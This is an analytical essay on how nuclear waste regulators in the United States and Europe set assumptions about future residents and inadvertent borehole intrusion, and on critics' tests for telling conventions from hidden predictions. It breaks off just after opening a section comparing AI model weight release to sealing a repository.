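
This is a good answer if the aim is to describe a typical future resident, but it does not address Pigford's argument about an upper bound. He thought it unreasonable to assume that no subsistence farmer would live there in any of thousands of generations. If the chance of one living there were only 1 in 1,000 in each generation, independently of the others, the chance of it happening at least once in 3,000 generations would be about 95 percent. Nobody knows the real figure, but a way of life that is absent today can still be likely to appear at some time in the next million years.

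In places, EPA defended the average diet by saying that society has chosen to protect people who live roughly as the neighbours do now, which requires no forecast. But it also wrote that the most likely future water uses would be where they are today, since there was "no reason to anticipate that they will cease". A reader who accepts the standard for that reason is relying on a prediction.

### Why 18 kilometres?

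The rule requires DOE to place the resident outside the controlled area but does not specify a numerical distance from the repository. The controlled area may extend no farther south than a line of latitude about 18 kilometres from the waste, along the southern edge of the Nevada Test Site, a federal reservation.

EPA considered locations for the resident from about 5 kilometres from the repository to the farms near the California border. It first proposed Lathrop Wells, then moved the location about 2 kilometres closer because Nye County was planning development in between. Some commenters wanted the resident at the edge of the repository, and another thought 30 kilometres was reasonable.

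EPA argued that a resident at 18 kilometres would probably receive a higher dose than someone much closer. Near the mountain, the groundwater is deeper and the land rougher, so a household might pay for drinking water but not for enough to irrigate a garden. Its drinking water would be more contaminated, but it would take in less contamination from food. The argument is plausible at today's pumping costs. When a commenter objected that nobody can predict economic conditions, EPA agreed and said it used current conditions for that reason.

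Pigford had already identified a weakness in this reasoning in his dissent. Farmers often bring in water from elsewhere, and there was a proposal to pump groundwater commercially near Yucca Mountain. The important location is where the contaminated water comes out of the ground, and that water could irrigate crops many kilometres away. A large, well-financed pumping project could also afford a deeper well than a single household could.

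Pigford, by contrast, thought nobody lived closer because the government owned the land. Both explanations may be partly true. EPA's points about terrain and depth would still hold if the reservation disappeared, but the line's exact position would no longer be justified. The rule measures from the edge of the reservation, so a calculation that runs for up to a million years relies on a present-day government boundary. The Academy had concluded that nobody can count on institutions to protect a site for even a small part of that time.

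### Present-day people whom the survey leaves out

The Paiute and Shoshone tribes objected to the resident for other reasons. They told EPA that they use the Yucca Mountain area for traditional purposes, including gathering, and that their use of springs, wildlife and wild plants could significantly change the calculation. Some tribes contended that their way of life gave them less shielding from radiation and exposed them by routes that DOE's earlier studies had left out. Members of the Elko Band said they hunted and gathered in areas the repository would directly affect.

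The tribes were describing what people were doing at the time in the region whose present conditions the rule is modeled on, so these objections did not require EPA to imagine a future society. EPA had drawn the resident's diet from a single town.

EPA concluded that the resident would fully protect tribal members, for four reasons:

- **Springs.** The tribes appeared to use springs around Ash Meadows, which probably come from a deep aquifer in carbonate rock. Water generally flows upward from it into the shallower aquifer that the repository might contaminate. Any contamination that did move down would be heavily diluted.
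- **Wild food.** Plants that nobody irrigates, and the animals that eat them, should pick up less contamination than crops and livestock raised on well water. Gas escaping from the repository would add very little.
- **Distance.** Ash Meadows is about 30 kilometres from the repository, compared with 18 for the resident.
- **Time.** The resident lives in the area all year, whereas the tribes' use of it appeared to be intermittent.

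The physical argument is reasonably strong, since contamination that travels in groundwater should affect someone who lives on well water and irrigated food more than someone who gathers wild plants. But it is less certain than "fully protective" suggests. EPA acknowledged that DOE had not resolved whether contamination could reach the carbonate aquifer. EPA also used "apparently" and "appears" when describing where and how often the tribes used springs, and the tribes could have corrected those descriptions.

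EPA agreed that consulting the tribes about its risk model was appropriate, but by its own account it began only after publishing the proposed rule in August 1999, when it had already chosen the resident. It held a conference call in mid-October, a meeting in San Francisco on 29 October and a workshop on 22 November, four days before the comment period closed. One commenter said that full government-to-government consultation with the Timbisha Shoshone Tribe had not taken place.

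Commenters had also asked EPA to work with the tribes on a separate risk model, based on the tribes' diets and land use, and to compare its results with the dose to the RMEI. EPA's response repeated its four reasons for expecting a lower dose but did not include a calculation.

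## How other countries and international bodies treat future intrusion

European regulators mostly start from the same international advice on intrusion, but they disagree about when someone might drill into the waste, whose dose to calculate and how high a dose to accept. Their documents give doses in millisieverts (mSv), and 1 mSv is 100 millirem.

### Why intrusion has its own category

In Publication 81, the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP) divides the ways a repository could expose people to radiation into two categories, natural processes and human intrusion. In Publication 122, on geological disposal, it advises that the dose and risk constraints for a repository's planned evolution do not apply to inadvertent intrusion.

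A dose constraint works as a planning tool because the developer can keep changing the design until the projected dose is low enough. But someone who drills into the waste bypasses the rock and the containers, so a better design may do little to protect the person handling what comes up. ASNR, the French nuclear safety authority, takes this view in its *Rapport d'expertise N° 2025-00263* (2025). Its experts, following ICRP, regard possible high doses at the surface as an unavoidable result of assuming that every line of defence has failed.

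Another reason is that no one knows how often people will drill. In *Radiological Protection Objectives for the Land-based Disposal of Solid Radioactive Wastes*, Britain's Health Protection Agency recommended dose criteria for inadvertent intrusion because its likelihood is "highly uncertain", and a risk constraint of 1 in 100,000 per year for other events. Like the Academy's consequence-only test, a dose criterion can be applied without estimating how likely intrusion is.

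ICRP offers reference levels instead of constraints. For an existing exposure situation, in which contamination is already present when authorities have to decide what to do, the level is between 1 and 20 mSv a year. For an emergency, it is between 20 and 100 mSv in the first year. The levels are meant for the authorities in place when an intrusion happens, who might close a contaminated well or move people away.

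Those authorities can act only after they recognize the exposure. An inadvertent intruder does not know about the waste, so a family could drink from a contaminated well for years before anyone applied a reference level. For a designer today, the levels are only a benchmark. ICRP advises using dose and risk criteria for the very long term to compare options rather than to measure harm to health. It has since taken a similar approach to shallower disposal, according to AFOMP's *ICRP Publication 159 on Radiological Protection in Surface and Near Surface Disposal* (2026).

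### Intruders who know about the waste

Regulators generally leave deliberate intruders out of the assessment. In *Deep Geological Repositories* (2020), the Swiss nuclear regulator, ENSI, lets applicants ignore intentional intrusion and intentional damage. Sweden's nuclear waste company, SKB, also considers only inadvertent actions, which its *Handling of future human actions, PSAR version* (2023) defines as actions by people who do not know about the repository or its nature, including its purpose and what their actions would cause.

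The argument for the exclusion is that people who understand the hazard can take responsibility for it. For example, a future society might open a repository to recover the uranium and plutonium in spent fuel. It could measure the radiation, protect its workers and reseal the tunnels. Today's designers have no obvious right to prevent this and little ability to do so, since rock cannot keep out determined people with the machinery to reach the waste.

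This argument is weaker when the intruders endanger other people. They might leave contaminated rubble for neighbours or descendants who never agreed to the risk, and a saboteur would intend the harm. Regulators can reasonably refuse to hold a designer responsible for such acts, but the resulting safety assessment leaves out the harm to the victims.

### How analysts derive an intrusion scenario

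In 2013 the IAEA started a project to give its member states a common way to handle inadvertent intrusion. Participants from more than 20 countries worked on it in two phases until 2018. The IAEA's *Human Intrusion in the Context of Disposal of Radioactive Waste (HIDRA)* describes the resulting approach for selecting scenarios and protective measures.

*Review on Assessment Methodology for Human Intrusion Into a Repository* (Cho, 2016) uses international recommendations and HIDRA's discussions to set the premises about society that an analyst starts from, then describes a method for deriving measures against intrusion. Cho notes that future habits and technology are hard to predict, as is the date when intrusion becomes possible. The usual solution is to assume today's technology.

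The depth of the waste then limits which intrusions are assessed. After a shallow disposal site closes, people might build a road or a house on it, or let children play there, and the IAEA considers such everyday intrusions very likely. None of them would reach waste several hundred metres down. ASNR reports that, for geological repositories, HIDRA suggested assessing intrusion by deep boreholes.

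SKB derived its scenarios in a similar way for SFR, its repository for short-lived waste under the Baltic Sea at Forsmark. It began with 3 factors concerning society and 14 kinds of human activity, ranging from wells and mines to landfills and explosions. It examined how these could affect the features that keep the repository safe, and selected four scenarios:

- someone drills into the repository and brings up waste;
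- a household drills a water well into it;
- people build a dam nearby, which makes groundwater flow faster;
- people dig a mine or a rock cavern nearby.

SKB describes these as illustrative rather than complete.

HIDRA's participants wanted developers to use such scenarios to look for improvements. For example, oversight and records might prevent an intrusion, and dividing a repository into compartments would reduce how much radioactive material one borehole could release. A developer can compare two layouts by imagining the same borehole through each, without believing that anyone will drill it.

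Under the IAEA's general disposal standard, how far a developer should take this search for improvements depends on the calculated dose. Below 1 mSv a year, the developer need not make further efforts against intrusion. Between 1 and 20 mSv, reasonable efforts are warranted, and above 20 mSv the developer should consider other options, such as burying the waste below the surface. HIDRA's participants pointed out that not all of this advice suits geological disposal, which is already considered the most effective protection against intruders.

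### Four national approaches

Finland and France specify both what kind of drilling to assume and the earliest date it could happen. *Disposal of Nuclear Waste* (2018), from the Finnish regulator STUK, requires developers to consider at least a medium-deep water well at the site and a borehole that hits a waste package. France's Guide No. 1, from ASNR's predecessor ASN, lists three ways people could be exposed: drillers handle cores of high-level waste, a badly sealed hole connects the waste to an aquifer, or someone pumps water from a deep aquifer for drinking or farming.

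Sweden and Switzerland leave more to the applicant. The Swedish Radiation Safety Authority (2008) defines intrusion broadly, covering any that can affect a repository's protective capability. Under its general advice, applicants should present several scenarios, including drilling into the repository, and under a related regulation they should include cases that illustrate the harm to the intruders. Under ENSI's guideline, Swiss applicants must treat human actions in a way that seems credible to present-day society. *Considerations of Future Human Actions for a Deep Geological Repository in Switzerland* (Wuest, Mayer and colleagues, 2025) explains that Nagra, the organization responsible for Swiss disposal, chose borehole scenarios when it applied for a general licence in November 2024.

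| Country | Assumed act | Earliest date after closure | Who is exposed | Is a probability used? | Is there a numerical limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | Water well; borehole that hits a package | 200 years | Not specified for intrusion | Yes, where practicable | No dose limit, but exposures that could cause direct radiation injury must be very unlikely |
| France | Core drilling; badly sealed borehole; deep water well | 500 years | Drillers and water users, in the current application | Not to calculate the dose, but likelihood affects the judgment | No, only a reference level of 1–20 mSv a year |
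| Sweden | Several acts, including drilling into the repository | 300 years, chosen by SKB | Intruders and people nearby | Not in SKB's dose calculations | SKB uses the IAEA's levels of 1 and 20 mSv |
| Switzerland | Acts credible to present-day society; Nagra chose boreholes | 100 years, chosen by Nagra | The surrounding population; Nagra excludes drillers | The guideline does not ask for one | ENSI refers to the IAEA's criteria |

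Finland's regulator, STUK, classifies boreholes as "rare events", along with rock movements that could break a canister, and therefore asks developers to assess the probability of both. Its disposal regulation defines rare events as having a very low probability, so STUK is already assuming that drilling is very unlikely when it classifies it this way.

All four countries have to decide when people might forget the waste. SKB assumes that present-day social conditions and technology continue throughout the assessment. But people today know where SFR is, and if they always knew, nobody could drill into it by accident. SKB therefore makes one exception and assumes that this knowledge may disappear after 300 years. France's guide describes 500 years as a reasonable minimum for how long memory of a repository will last, which sounds more like a forecast than an assumption.

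The date matters most for radioactive materials that decay quickly. Caesium-137 has a half-life of about 30 years, so the fraction remaining after *t* years is 2^(−*t*/30):

| Years after closure | Caesium-137 remaining |
|---|---|
| 100 | 10% |
| 200 | 1% |
| 300 | 0.1% |
| 500 | 0.001% |

Someone who drills after 100 years would encounter about 10,000 times as much caesium-137 as someone who drills into the same waste after 500 years. The amount of americium-241, which has a half-life of about 430 years, would fall by only about half over the same period. Assuming a later drilling date can therefore greatly reduce a drill crew's calculated dose from some wastes, but the reduction is much smaller for others. It has little effect on doses from groundwater many thousands of years later.

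### A borehole through Cigéo

France is now applying its rules in a licensing case. In January 2023 Andra, the national waste agency, applied to build Cigéo, a repository about 500 metres deep in clay in eastern France. It would hold high-level waste and long-lived intermediate-level waste in separate areas. Andra had earlier sorted its intrusion scenarios by plausibility, but after an IAEA-led review it put them in a category of their own, as ICRP does.

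Andra's application contains four boreholes. Two of them expose the driller soon after people forget the site:

- A driller brings up a core of waste and examines it for 10 minutes from 40 centimetres away. The radioactive part is up to 69 centimetres long for high-level waste and 1 metre for intermediate-level waste.
- A driller stands for 5 minutes in a plume of radioactive gas from the intermediate-level waste.

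The other two scenarios expose people who use well water long after the drilling. In one, a crew exploring for geothermal energy stops at the repository and abandons a hole 44.5 centimetres wide. Contamination rises through the hole to an aquifer tapped by a well directly above the waste. In the other, a narrower hole drilled to find water connects the aquifers above and below the clay, and contaminated water reaches a well about 20 kilometres away. Andra assumes that both holes are filled with loose, permeable material that does not hold back radioactive atoms.

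ASNR's experts noted that Andra could have made the core scenario more pessimistic by assuming a longer core, a longer examination or radioactive dust in the air. If the driller examined the core for an hour, the direct radiation dose would be six times as high. They accepted Andra's version because such drilling is highly improbable and the result is too uncertain to treat as a precise dose. Their decision is reasonable if the purpose is only to show that a driller could receive a significant dose.

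ASNR's standing advisory group on waste, the Groupe permanent d'experts pour les déchets, reviewed the results in June 2025. Its *Avis relatif au dossier de demande d'autorisation de création du projet Cigéo* (2025) puts the dose at a few tens of millisieverts a year, under Andra's pessimistic assumptions, if a borehole or an undetected fault cuts through the intermediate-level waste. The objective for the repository's normal evolution is 0.25 millisieverts a year, about a hundredth as much.

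A dose of a few tens of millisieverts is at or above the top of ICRP's range of 1 to 20 millisieverts. The group treated the range as an order of magnitude rather than a threshold, and judged the doses compatible with it because the scenarios were very unlikely and their assumptions severe. The severity of the assumptions concerns the calculation itself, but citing low likelihood brings likelihood back into a test that was supposed to work without it, and the group attached no number to "very unlikely".

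The site's depth and lack of exceptional natural resources give Andra good reason to expect few drillers in the near future, but less reason to expect this over the hundreds of thousands of years in which the water could carry contamination to a well. If the group had ignored likelihood, it could have defended the dose only by pointing to how severe the assumptions were.

The group also used the borehole scenario as HIDRA intended, and its advice is useful even if nobody ever drills at Cigéo. The group asked Andra to repeat the calculation with less pessimistic assumptions and to study whether dividing the repository into compartments with extra tunnel seals would reduce the long-term dose from a badly sealed borehole.

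Members of the public raised a different human failure, in which an economic or political crisis makes people abandon Cigéo before sealing it. ASNR's experts developed the assumptions with them, then modelled tunnels that collapse and damage some of the clay above. If about 12 metres of clay stayed undamaged and the rock properties were unfavourable, 55 percent of the iodine-129 would leave the clay layer within a million years, compared with 23 percent if people had closed the same part-filled repository properly. If half a metre stayed undamaged, 95 percent would leave.

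The experts thought abandonment unlikely but could not rule it out, since Cigéo would operate for more than a century. They concluded that even simple backfill could preserve some of the repository's ability to contain the waste. This practical idea came from studying a scenario with no assigned probability, and studying a borehole scenario would not have led to it. Andra agreed to study the abandonment case for its next safety report.

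ASNR found Cigéo's safety case satisfactory for this stage, according to Radwaste Solutions' *France's Cigéo repository receives satisfactory safety review* (2025). The French government expects to issue the authorization decree in 2028, according to *Demande d'autorisation de création du centre de stockage de déchets radioactifs Cigéo* by France's environmental authority (Ae).

### A well through SFR

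The calculated doses are much lower at Forsmark, where SKB is extending its SFR repository for short-lived waste. A drill crew that brings up a metre of core would receive 0.014 mSv, and a construction worker who spends a year on ground containing the drilling debris would receive 0.022 mSv. People who drink from a well drilled into one of the new vaults would receive the highest dose, 1.3 mSv a year.

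SKB dates that well to the year 3000 at the earliest. The repository is under the sea, and it will take until then for the retreating shoreline to turn about three-quarters of the area above it into land. The date therefore depends more on the local coastline than on any assumption about how long people will remember the repository.

The well's dose of 1.3 mSv is just inside the range in which the IAEA expects reasonable efforts to reduce the likelihood or effects of intrusion. SKB responded that it had already made that effort by choosing geological disposal. This is a fair defence of the design, but SKB used the scenario to confirm an earlier decision rather than to find improvements. The Swedish Radiation Safety Authority approved SKB's preliminary safety report in November 2024 (*Godkännande av SKB:s preliminära säkerhetsredovisning och beslut om ytterligare villkor*).

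### What the differences prove

Some of the variation has physical causes. Nobody can drill an ordinary household well through the seabed at Forsmark, and a developer in France has to consider aquifers that Nevada does not have. But there is no known reason why people would forget a repository after 100 years in Switzerland, 200 in Finland and 500 in France, so those dates are choices rather than scientific requirements.

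A choice of this kind can still be sensible. Two countries could crash-test cars at different speeds without either being wrong about how fast people drive. Either test would be sensible if it revealed weaknesses that a designer could correct and covered the harm that the public would expect it to cover.

The four countries are hard to rank by strictness because a country can combine a demanding assumption with a lenient one. Nagra assumes drilling could begin after only 100 years, when a crew might encounter a great deal of caesium-137, but it leaves out the crew's dose because of the regulatory framework, probably because the IAEA's criteria concern doses to the population. Wuest and colleagues report that Nagra's calculated doses are "well below the regulatory limits", but those doses exclude the people closest to the waste. France includes the crew but assumes no intrusion for the first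 500 years. The Yucca Mountain test also omits the drillers' dose, but it sets a firm limit of 1 mSv a year for late intrusions, which France's few tens of millisieverts would far exceed.

Agreement between countries is not strong evidence either, because their regulators and developers draw on the same ICRP and IAEA advice. All four countries consider drilling, and Andra cites international practice for assuming one borehole at a time, but they could all have overlooked the same possibility, as the abandonment scenario at Cigéo suggests.

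Developers can find out how much these choices matter by repeating their calculations with each other's assumptions. Andra could calculate the core driller's dose after 100 years instead of 500, and Nagra could include the drill crew. If the results gave a reason to change either design, the regulator would have to explain why its own assumptions were the better test. Otherwise, the choice of assumptions would matter little for the design.

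## How to tell a convention from a hidden guess

A single number in a rule can combine a factual claim about the future, a value choice about whom to protect, and a simplification that makes the calculation possible. The 3,000 acre-feet of well water in the Yucca Mountain rule combines all three. EPA started from the water that farms, houses and planned buildings near the site would use, and expecting later residents to use about as much is a factual claim. The rule assumes that a resident drinks water with the average contamination of that whole volume, not water from one badly placed household well, which is a choice about whom to protect. EPA also ruled out the smallest volumes because nobody could model them credibly, which is a simplification.

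Someone who doubts the factual claim can look for evidence, at least for the next few decades. Someone who thinks the standard should protect the unluckiest household has to argue about fairness, because no measurement will settle that question. A modeller who doubts the simplification can run a more detailed calculation and see whether the answer changes.

An assumption is a hidden guess when the regulator's conclusion depends on it being factually true but the regulator presents it as merely agreed, or as science. It is a convention when the conclusion would hold even if the regulator had no opinion about the future. The same number can therefore be a convention in one argument and a hidden guess in another. For example, a regulator can say "DOE passed the test we set" without believing anything about future wells, but it can't say "people near Yucca Mountain will be safe" without such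 a belief.

### The case against stipulated people

The philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette (1996), in *Science versus educated guessing*, argued that the public often rejects experts' advice because experts present educated guesses as facts. She praised the Academy's committee for admitting that nobody can estimate how often people will break into a repository, but criticized it for being less careful about geology. In 1992 a panel of 14 reviewers, mostly geologists, had told DOE that projections of volcanic activity and of the future value of minerals involved "substantial uncertainties that cannot be quantified using standard statistical methods". The committee did not discuss their report. She also thought million-year assessments especially doubtful if the repository can be affected by human activities, which the committee admitted nobody can predict.

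She developed the objection in *Academy Recommendations on the Proposed Yucca Mountain Waste Repository* (1997). The committee wanted EPA to limit risk instead of dose. To calculate risk, an analyst must assume how likely people are to be exposed. She wrote that citizens who accepted a risk limit before anyone had specified the assumptions would be signing "a blank check". She imagined people receiving high doses and protesting, and officials then calculating that the risk had been very low all along. She wanted a dose limit as well, because people can usually measure a dose and the limit applies whatever an analyst assumes about the population.

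This remedy works when someone is present to take the measurement. It helps less before licensing, when the dose also comes from a calculation about a hypothetical person. EPA set a dose limit for Yucca Mountain but still had to invent the RMEI. Shrader-Frechette's point about timing is stronger, because the public cannot judge how strict a limit is without seeing the assumptions that go with it.

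She also had an ethical objection. According to the University of California Press, her book *Burying Uncertainty* argues that burying the waste wrongs both people alive now and later generations, who are all owed equal treatment, fair procedures and the chance to give or refuse informed consent. This is a problem for conventions about future people, because the people who will live with the waste cannot agree to them. A defender can correctly answer that they cannot consent to waste left at the surface either, but public rulemaking still gives a convention the agreement of only one of the generations it affects.

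Rodney Ewing, a University of Michigan professor who had reviewed the safety calculations for both American sites, made a more technical case to a federal commission on nuclear waste in *Standards & Regulations for the Geologic Disposal of Spent Nuclear Fuel* (Ewing, 2011). He wrote that the prescribed drilling rate matters most at WIPP, and he thought it unfortunate that the judgment of safety "essentially rests on assumptions about the future" rather than on the rock. At Yucca Mountain, DOE's calculation relies heavily on the ground between the repository and the resident to dilute contamination and hold it back, so moving the resident farther away makes up for a leakier repository. EPA wrote the standard while DOE was studying the site, which Ewing thought gave people the "perhaps fair" impression that EPA had adjusted the standard to suit the site.

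Ewing also distrusted the numbers. An assessment links dozens of models, and at WIPP these needed more than a thousand inputs. Errors can enter at every step, so he regarded the output as qualitative, even though it looks quantitative. He wrote that calculating the dose to a person 18 kilometres from Yucca Mountain in a million years "diminishes the credibility of all who participate in such an effort".

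The combined criticism is that a regulator fixes a quantity nobody knows, analysts use it to calculate a precise dose or release, and officials compare the result with a limit and announce that the site is safe. Everyone may have been honest and competent, but the announcement doesn't mention that the quantity was unknown. The choice between pass and fail makes this worse because it leaves no room for "we cannot tell". Shrader-Frechette (1994), in *Science, environmental risk assessment, and the frame problem*, had warned that questions with only two possible answers influence what an inquiry finds.

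Neither critic thinks analysts can do without judgment. Shrader-Frechette called some expert judgments unavoidable. She objected mainly that experts were overconfident and often gave no limits of error. In the University of Michigan's *Expert suggests way of assessing safety of nuclear waste disposal site*, Ewing said he was "certainly not saying that the site isn't safe", only that the assessment should not be the sole criterion.

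Ewing's own proposal also contains a convention. He wanted each barrier to work independently. If the standard covers 2,000 years and the canisters should last 5,000, the repository must still meet the limit without them. Nobody expects the canisters to vanish, but the assumption is useful because it shows how much the rest of the system can do. He also wanted planners to avoid places where people have extracted resources, a condition WIPP's location does not meet. That advice is sensible for the next century, but over longer periods its value depends on which minerals people will want, which the 1992 reviewers said nobody could quantify.

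### Why defenders want the assumptions fixed

Robert Fri, who chaired the Academy's committee, defended its approach in Resources' *Using Science Soundly* (1995). He pointed out that the definition of the exposed person can decide whether a site passes. An opponent of the repository would choose someone who drinks from the most contaminated spot, while a supporter would put everyone at a safe distance. Science can rule out some definitions, since a person can drink only so much water, but Fri thought regulators had to make a "judgment call" among the rest. He also thought it would help to admit that science cannot predict intrusion, because this would prevent a long argument about how likely it is.

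EPA gave a similar answer to commenters who wanted it to leave these details to NRC. It thought a public health standard would be unreasonable if it did not specify whom to assess and where. *EPA Perspective on Individual Protection Approaches for 40 CFR Part 197* (Czyscinski and Bartlett, 2002), by an EPA official and a consultant, describes what would happen if nobody specified these details. The parties could propose any number of futures with very different doses, and the regulator would have no reliable way to rank them. Its licensing decision could then be arbitrary, and opponents could challenge it in court.

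This is a strong argument for having a rule. The calculation requires a hypothetical person, so if the regulator does not specify one, DOE must, or the hearing may never end. Shrader-Frechette herself praised the committee for asking EPA to choose exposure scenarios through rulemaking with full public participation.

But the argument doesn't support any particular rule over another. Specifying a subsistence farmer would have ended the dispute just as well as specifying the RMEI. The critics worry about how much freedom the regulator has, which Czyscinski and Bartlett openly acknowledged. They noted that the regulator can choose values to give the representative individual an average dose "or any other dose desired".

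The need to reach a decision does not make a passing result evidence of safety. Shrader-Frechette accused DOE's risk assessors of making an "appeal to ignorance" by treating the failure to prove a site unsuitable as support for finding it suitable. She thought assessments of human error and interference were especially prone to this. A defender of the borehole test would make the same mistake by arguing that one hole must be enough because nobody can show intrusion will be frequent.

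### Five tests

Both sides accept that assumptions are necessary, and they disagree mainly about what a reader may conclude from the result. Five questions help settle this for a particular assumption, but each has a counterexample, so none is enough alone.

*Does the regulator state openly that the assumption is not a prediction?* Readers cannot allow for a stipulation they don't know about. But a disclaimer is easy to add, and a pension company can print "not a forecast" under a 6 percent growth rate and still expect customers to plan their retirement around it. It therefore also helps to check whether officials later defend the result by arguing that the assumption is likely.

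*Did someone other than the applicant choose the assumption, in public, before the results were known?* An applicant who knows which assumptions lead to a pass will be tempted to choose them, and others can be too. *Reasonableness of human intrusion provisions in EPA's HLW standard* reports that when analysts applied EPA's 1985 guidance to WIPP, intrusion dominated the preliminary results, and it appeared that the calculated releases could exceed the standard. Some people questioned EPA's treatment of intrusion after seeing those results, though they may have had good reasons.

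Formal separation between agencies may also not be enough. In *Environmental Risk and the Iron Triangle*, Shrader-Frechette (1995) described an alliance of industry, government and contractors promoting the Yucca Mountain site. And no procedure can turn a forecast into a convention. Life-expectancy tables would still be forecasts even if an independent office published them years before any insurer used them.

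If news about likely behaviour would oblige the regulator to change the assumption, the regulator was relying on a prediction of that behaviour. The exception is an assumption that changes by formula, since a formula can be used without a prediction. A landlord and tenant, for example, can link the rent to a price index without predicting inflation. For these assumptions, the test is whether the news would undermine the reason for using the formula.

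*Is the direction of its error known?* A regulator who knows that an assumption can only overstate the dose can rely on a passing result without believing the assumption. If the assumption might understate the dose, a passing result reassures only people who think the assumption is roughly accurate. EPA warned that the results of bounding analyses "may not be bounding at all" when analysts do not fully understand the uncertainties. Knowing the direction also doesn't help if the error makes the site look safer, as when leaving out the drillers' dose certainly lowers the calculated harm.

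*Would another reasonable assumption lead to the same decision?* The National Academies complained that public discussion of nuclear waste had often overlooked "whether the uncertainty matters". If assuming one borehole leads to the same decision as assuming ten, nobody has to defend the choice of one. However, a test that no repository could fail would also lead to the same decision under every assumption. Someone must also decide which alternatives are reasonable, and the applicant's critics are better placed than the applicant to propose them.

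### The tests applied

| Assumption | Openly not a prediction? | Chosen by others, in public and in advance? | Unaffected by news about behaviour? | Direction of error known? | Same verdict under a substitute? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single borehole at Yucca Mountain | Yes | Mostly | Yes | No | Yes for more boreholes; unknown for mines |
| WIPP drilling rate | Partly | Mostly | The formula is; the number isn't | No | Yes, so far |
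| 1-in-100 mining chance at WIPP | Partly | Mostly | Yes | No | Very probably, for the effects DOE must model |
| RMEI | Partly | Partly | No | No | Depends on DOE's margin |

The single-borehole assumption comes closest to a pure convention. Even if prospectors found gold under Yucca Mountain, the test would still show whether the repository could withstand one borehole, which is all EPA designed it to show. People would rightly want to know more than that after such a find. The National Academies also kept intrusion out of the combined risk estimate that they wanted regulators to compare with the standard, which makes it hard to mistake the borehole dose for part of a forecast of the repository's total risk.

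The borehole is rated only "mostly" independent because DOE works out the date of the drilling. Commenters also accused EPA of setting lax standards so that Yucca Mountain would pass. That charge is weak here, since the Academy had suggested the borehole years before DOE submitted its result, and nobody had a reason to distort the scenario when the dose was thousands of times below the limit. The direction of error is unknown because some clauses raise the calculated dose and others lower it.

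The WIPP drilling rate and mining chance are harder to classify, because EPA prescribes them openly but the results appear as probabilities. EPA fixed the formula for the drilling rate and the mining chance in public before DOE applied for certification, though people had already seen preliminary results for the site. The drilling rate has tripled because DOE applies the formula as companies drill more, although the change can look like a response to news.

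A better test of the formula is to imagine evidence that drilling will soon increase tenfold. DOE would keep using the past century's average, which wouldn't rise until the new wells were counted. EPA could defend this by saying that the formula gives every assessment a common basis and doesn't require a forecast of how long the boom will last.

Ewing's criticism also applies more strongly to WIPP than to the borehole, because DOE combines the stipulated rate with the geology in one result. DOE could separate them by also publishing the releases it calculates for one hit, five hits and fourteen hits. Readers could then see what the rock and the waste contribute, apart from the assumed drilling rate.

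For the mining chance, a critic might prefer to assume that mining is certain. The rule's odds of 1 in 100 per century add up to about 63 percent over 10,000 years. Let *q* be the calculated chance that releases exceed a given limit. Even if every such release happened in a future with mining, the chance of exceeding the limit when mining is certain could be no more than:

*q* ÷ 0.63 ≈ 1.6 × *q*

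In DOE's 2019 assessment, the chance of releasing more than 0.75 units was 1 in 1,000. If mining were certain, the chance of releasing more than 1 unit would be at most 1.6 in 1,000, well below the 1 in 10 that EPA allows. EPA's stricter limit applies to releases above 10 units, and WIPP would fail it only if more than 63 percent of the futures that release over 0.75 units also release over 10. That would be surprising, and DOE could check it using the futures it has already simulated.

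This bound holds only if mining is spread over the centuries as it is now. It also covers only the effect DOE has to model, which is how easily water moves through the surrounding rock. The exact odds of mining hardly matter for that effect, but the calculation leaves out miners who dig into the waste itself.

The RMEI mixes convention and forecast more than the other three do. EPA moved the resident about 2 kilometres because a county planned to develop the land in between. Czyscinski and Bartlett called a rigid reading of "present conditions" unreasonable, and wanted regulators to include growth that has "a high probability of occurring in the next decade or two". Including such growth requires a forecast, but it isn't a hidden guess because the forecast is short-term and openly stated.

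They rejected the subsistence farmer partly because nobody in Amargosa Valley lived that way, which fits a convention based on present habits. But they added that in such harsh conditions the way of life "appears unlikely" to be feasible. They had just argued that nobody can reliably rank alternative futures. If so, they cannot dismiss one as unlikely, and the remark is a hidden guess.

The evidence on whether the resident was defined independently is mixed. EPA and NRC used public rulemaking, but Congress had already chosen the site, and Pigford suspected that early dose estimates had influenced the Academy's committee. It is also unknown whether the definition overstates or understates the dose, because EPA chose a location and drinking water intake that raise the estimate but assumed an average diet.

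The technetium example gives a rough idea of how much a substitute could matter. An entirely local diet raised the dose about 3.5 times, and the smallest volume of water could raise it by up to 300 times, for a combined increase of about 1,000 times. DOE's borehole dose is about 9,000 times below its limit, so even this extreme substitute would not change the result of the borehole test. The result for the repository's main dose limit is equally secure only if DOE's margin exceeds the effect of any substitute a critic could reasonably propose.

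### Can a convention be wrong?

Regulators adopt conventions for a purpose, and a convention can be unfit for that purpose even though it makes no claim about the world. No discovery about future people could refute the single borehole, for example, but it could still be a reg­ulatory assumption that fails to serve its purpose. Calling an assumption a policy choice does not make it fit for use. Pigford complained that some scientifically invalid proposals for Yucca Mountain were "said to be justified on the grounds of policy".

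One way to find an unfit convention is to use it for a different decision. Fri noted that if regulators were choosing between a deep repository and scattered surface sites, analysing the risk of human intrusion might be crucial. A test that assumes one intrusion at each site would leave out a main advantage of depth, that far fewer people will dig there by accident. Assuming a single borehole may therefore be suitable for checking a deep repository but misleading when deciding whether to build one.

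Analysts can also run the test on designs they know are bad. They could give the modelled repository thinner packages or much wetter rock, then see which versions still pass. If a design that most engineers would reject passes easily, the test cannot support a claim that a passing design is good. DOE passed the borehole test by a large margin, so it is worth finding out which designs would fail it.

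Another check is to ask the people who rely on the verdict what they think it covers. If residents of Amargosa Valley thought the borehole result covered the drillers, EPA would have to include the drillers or describe the result differently.

Some apparent defects in a convention are harmless. The Academy recommended testing a repository at the time of its highest dose. Ewing objected, asking whether the worst repository should have the shortest compliance period. A badly designed repository would leak early and reach its peak soon, whereas an excellent one might reach a tiny peak only after a million years. But the bad repository would still fail the test, however short the period, because its early peak would be high. The convention would be unfit only if it let that repository pass.

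News about behaviour can also give a regulator reason to change a convention, though it can't refute one. Suppose water drillers begin to use bits that cut metal as easily as rock. Yucca Mountain's test, which assumes the techniques that are common now, would still be a clear and agreed procedure, but it would no longer show whether a package can resist ordinary drilling. NRC would then have a good reason to change the test without predicting how anyone will drill in 10,000 years. It should make the change publicly and before DOE recalculates the dose. If it waited for the new result, the public would have good reason to suspect the kind of after-the-fact justification that Shrader-Frechette described.

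## What current assessments and rules assume about people who modify AI models

A company about to publish an AI model's weights is in much the same position as DOE just before it seals a repository, because neither can correct a mistake afterwards.

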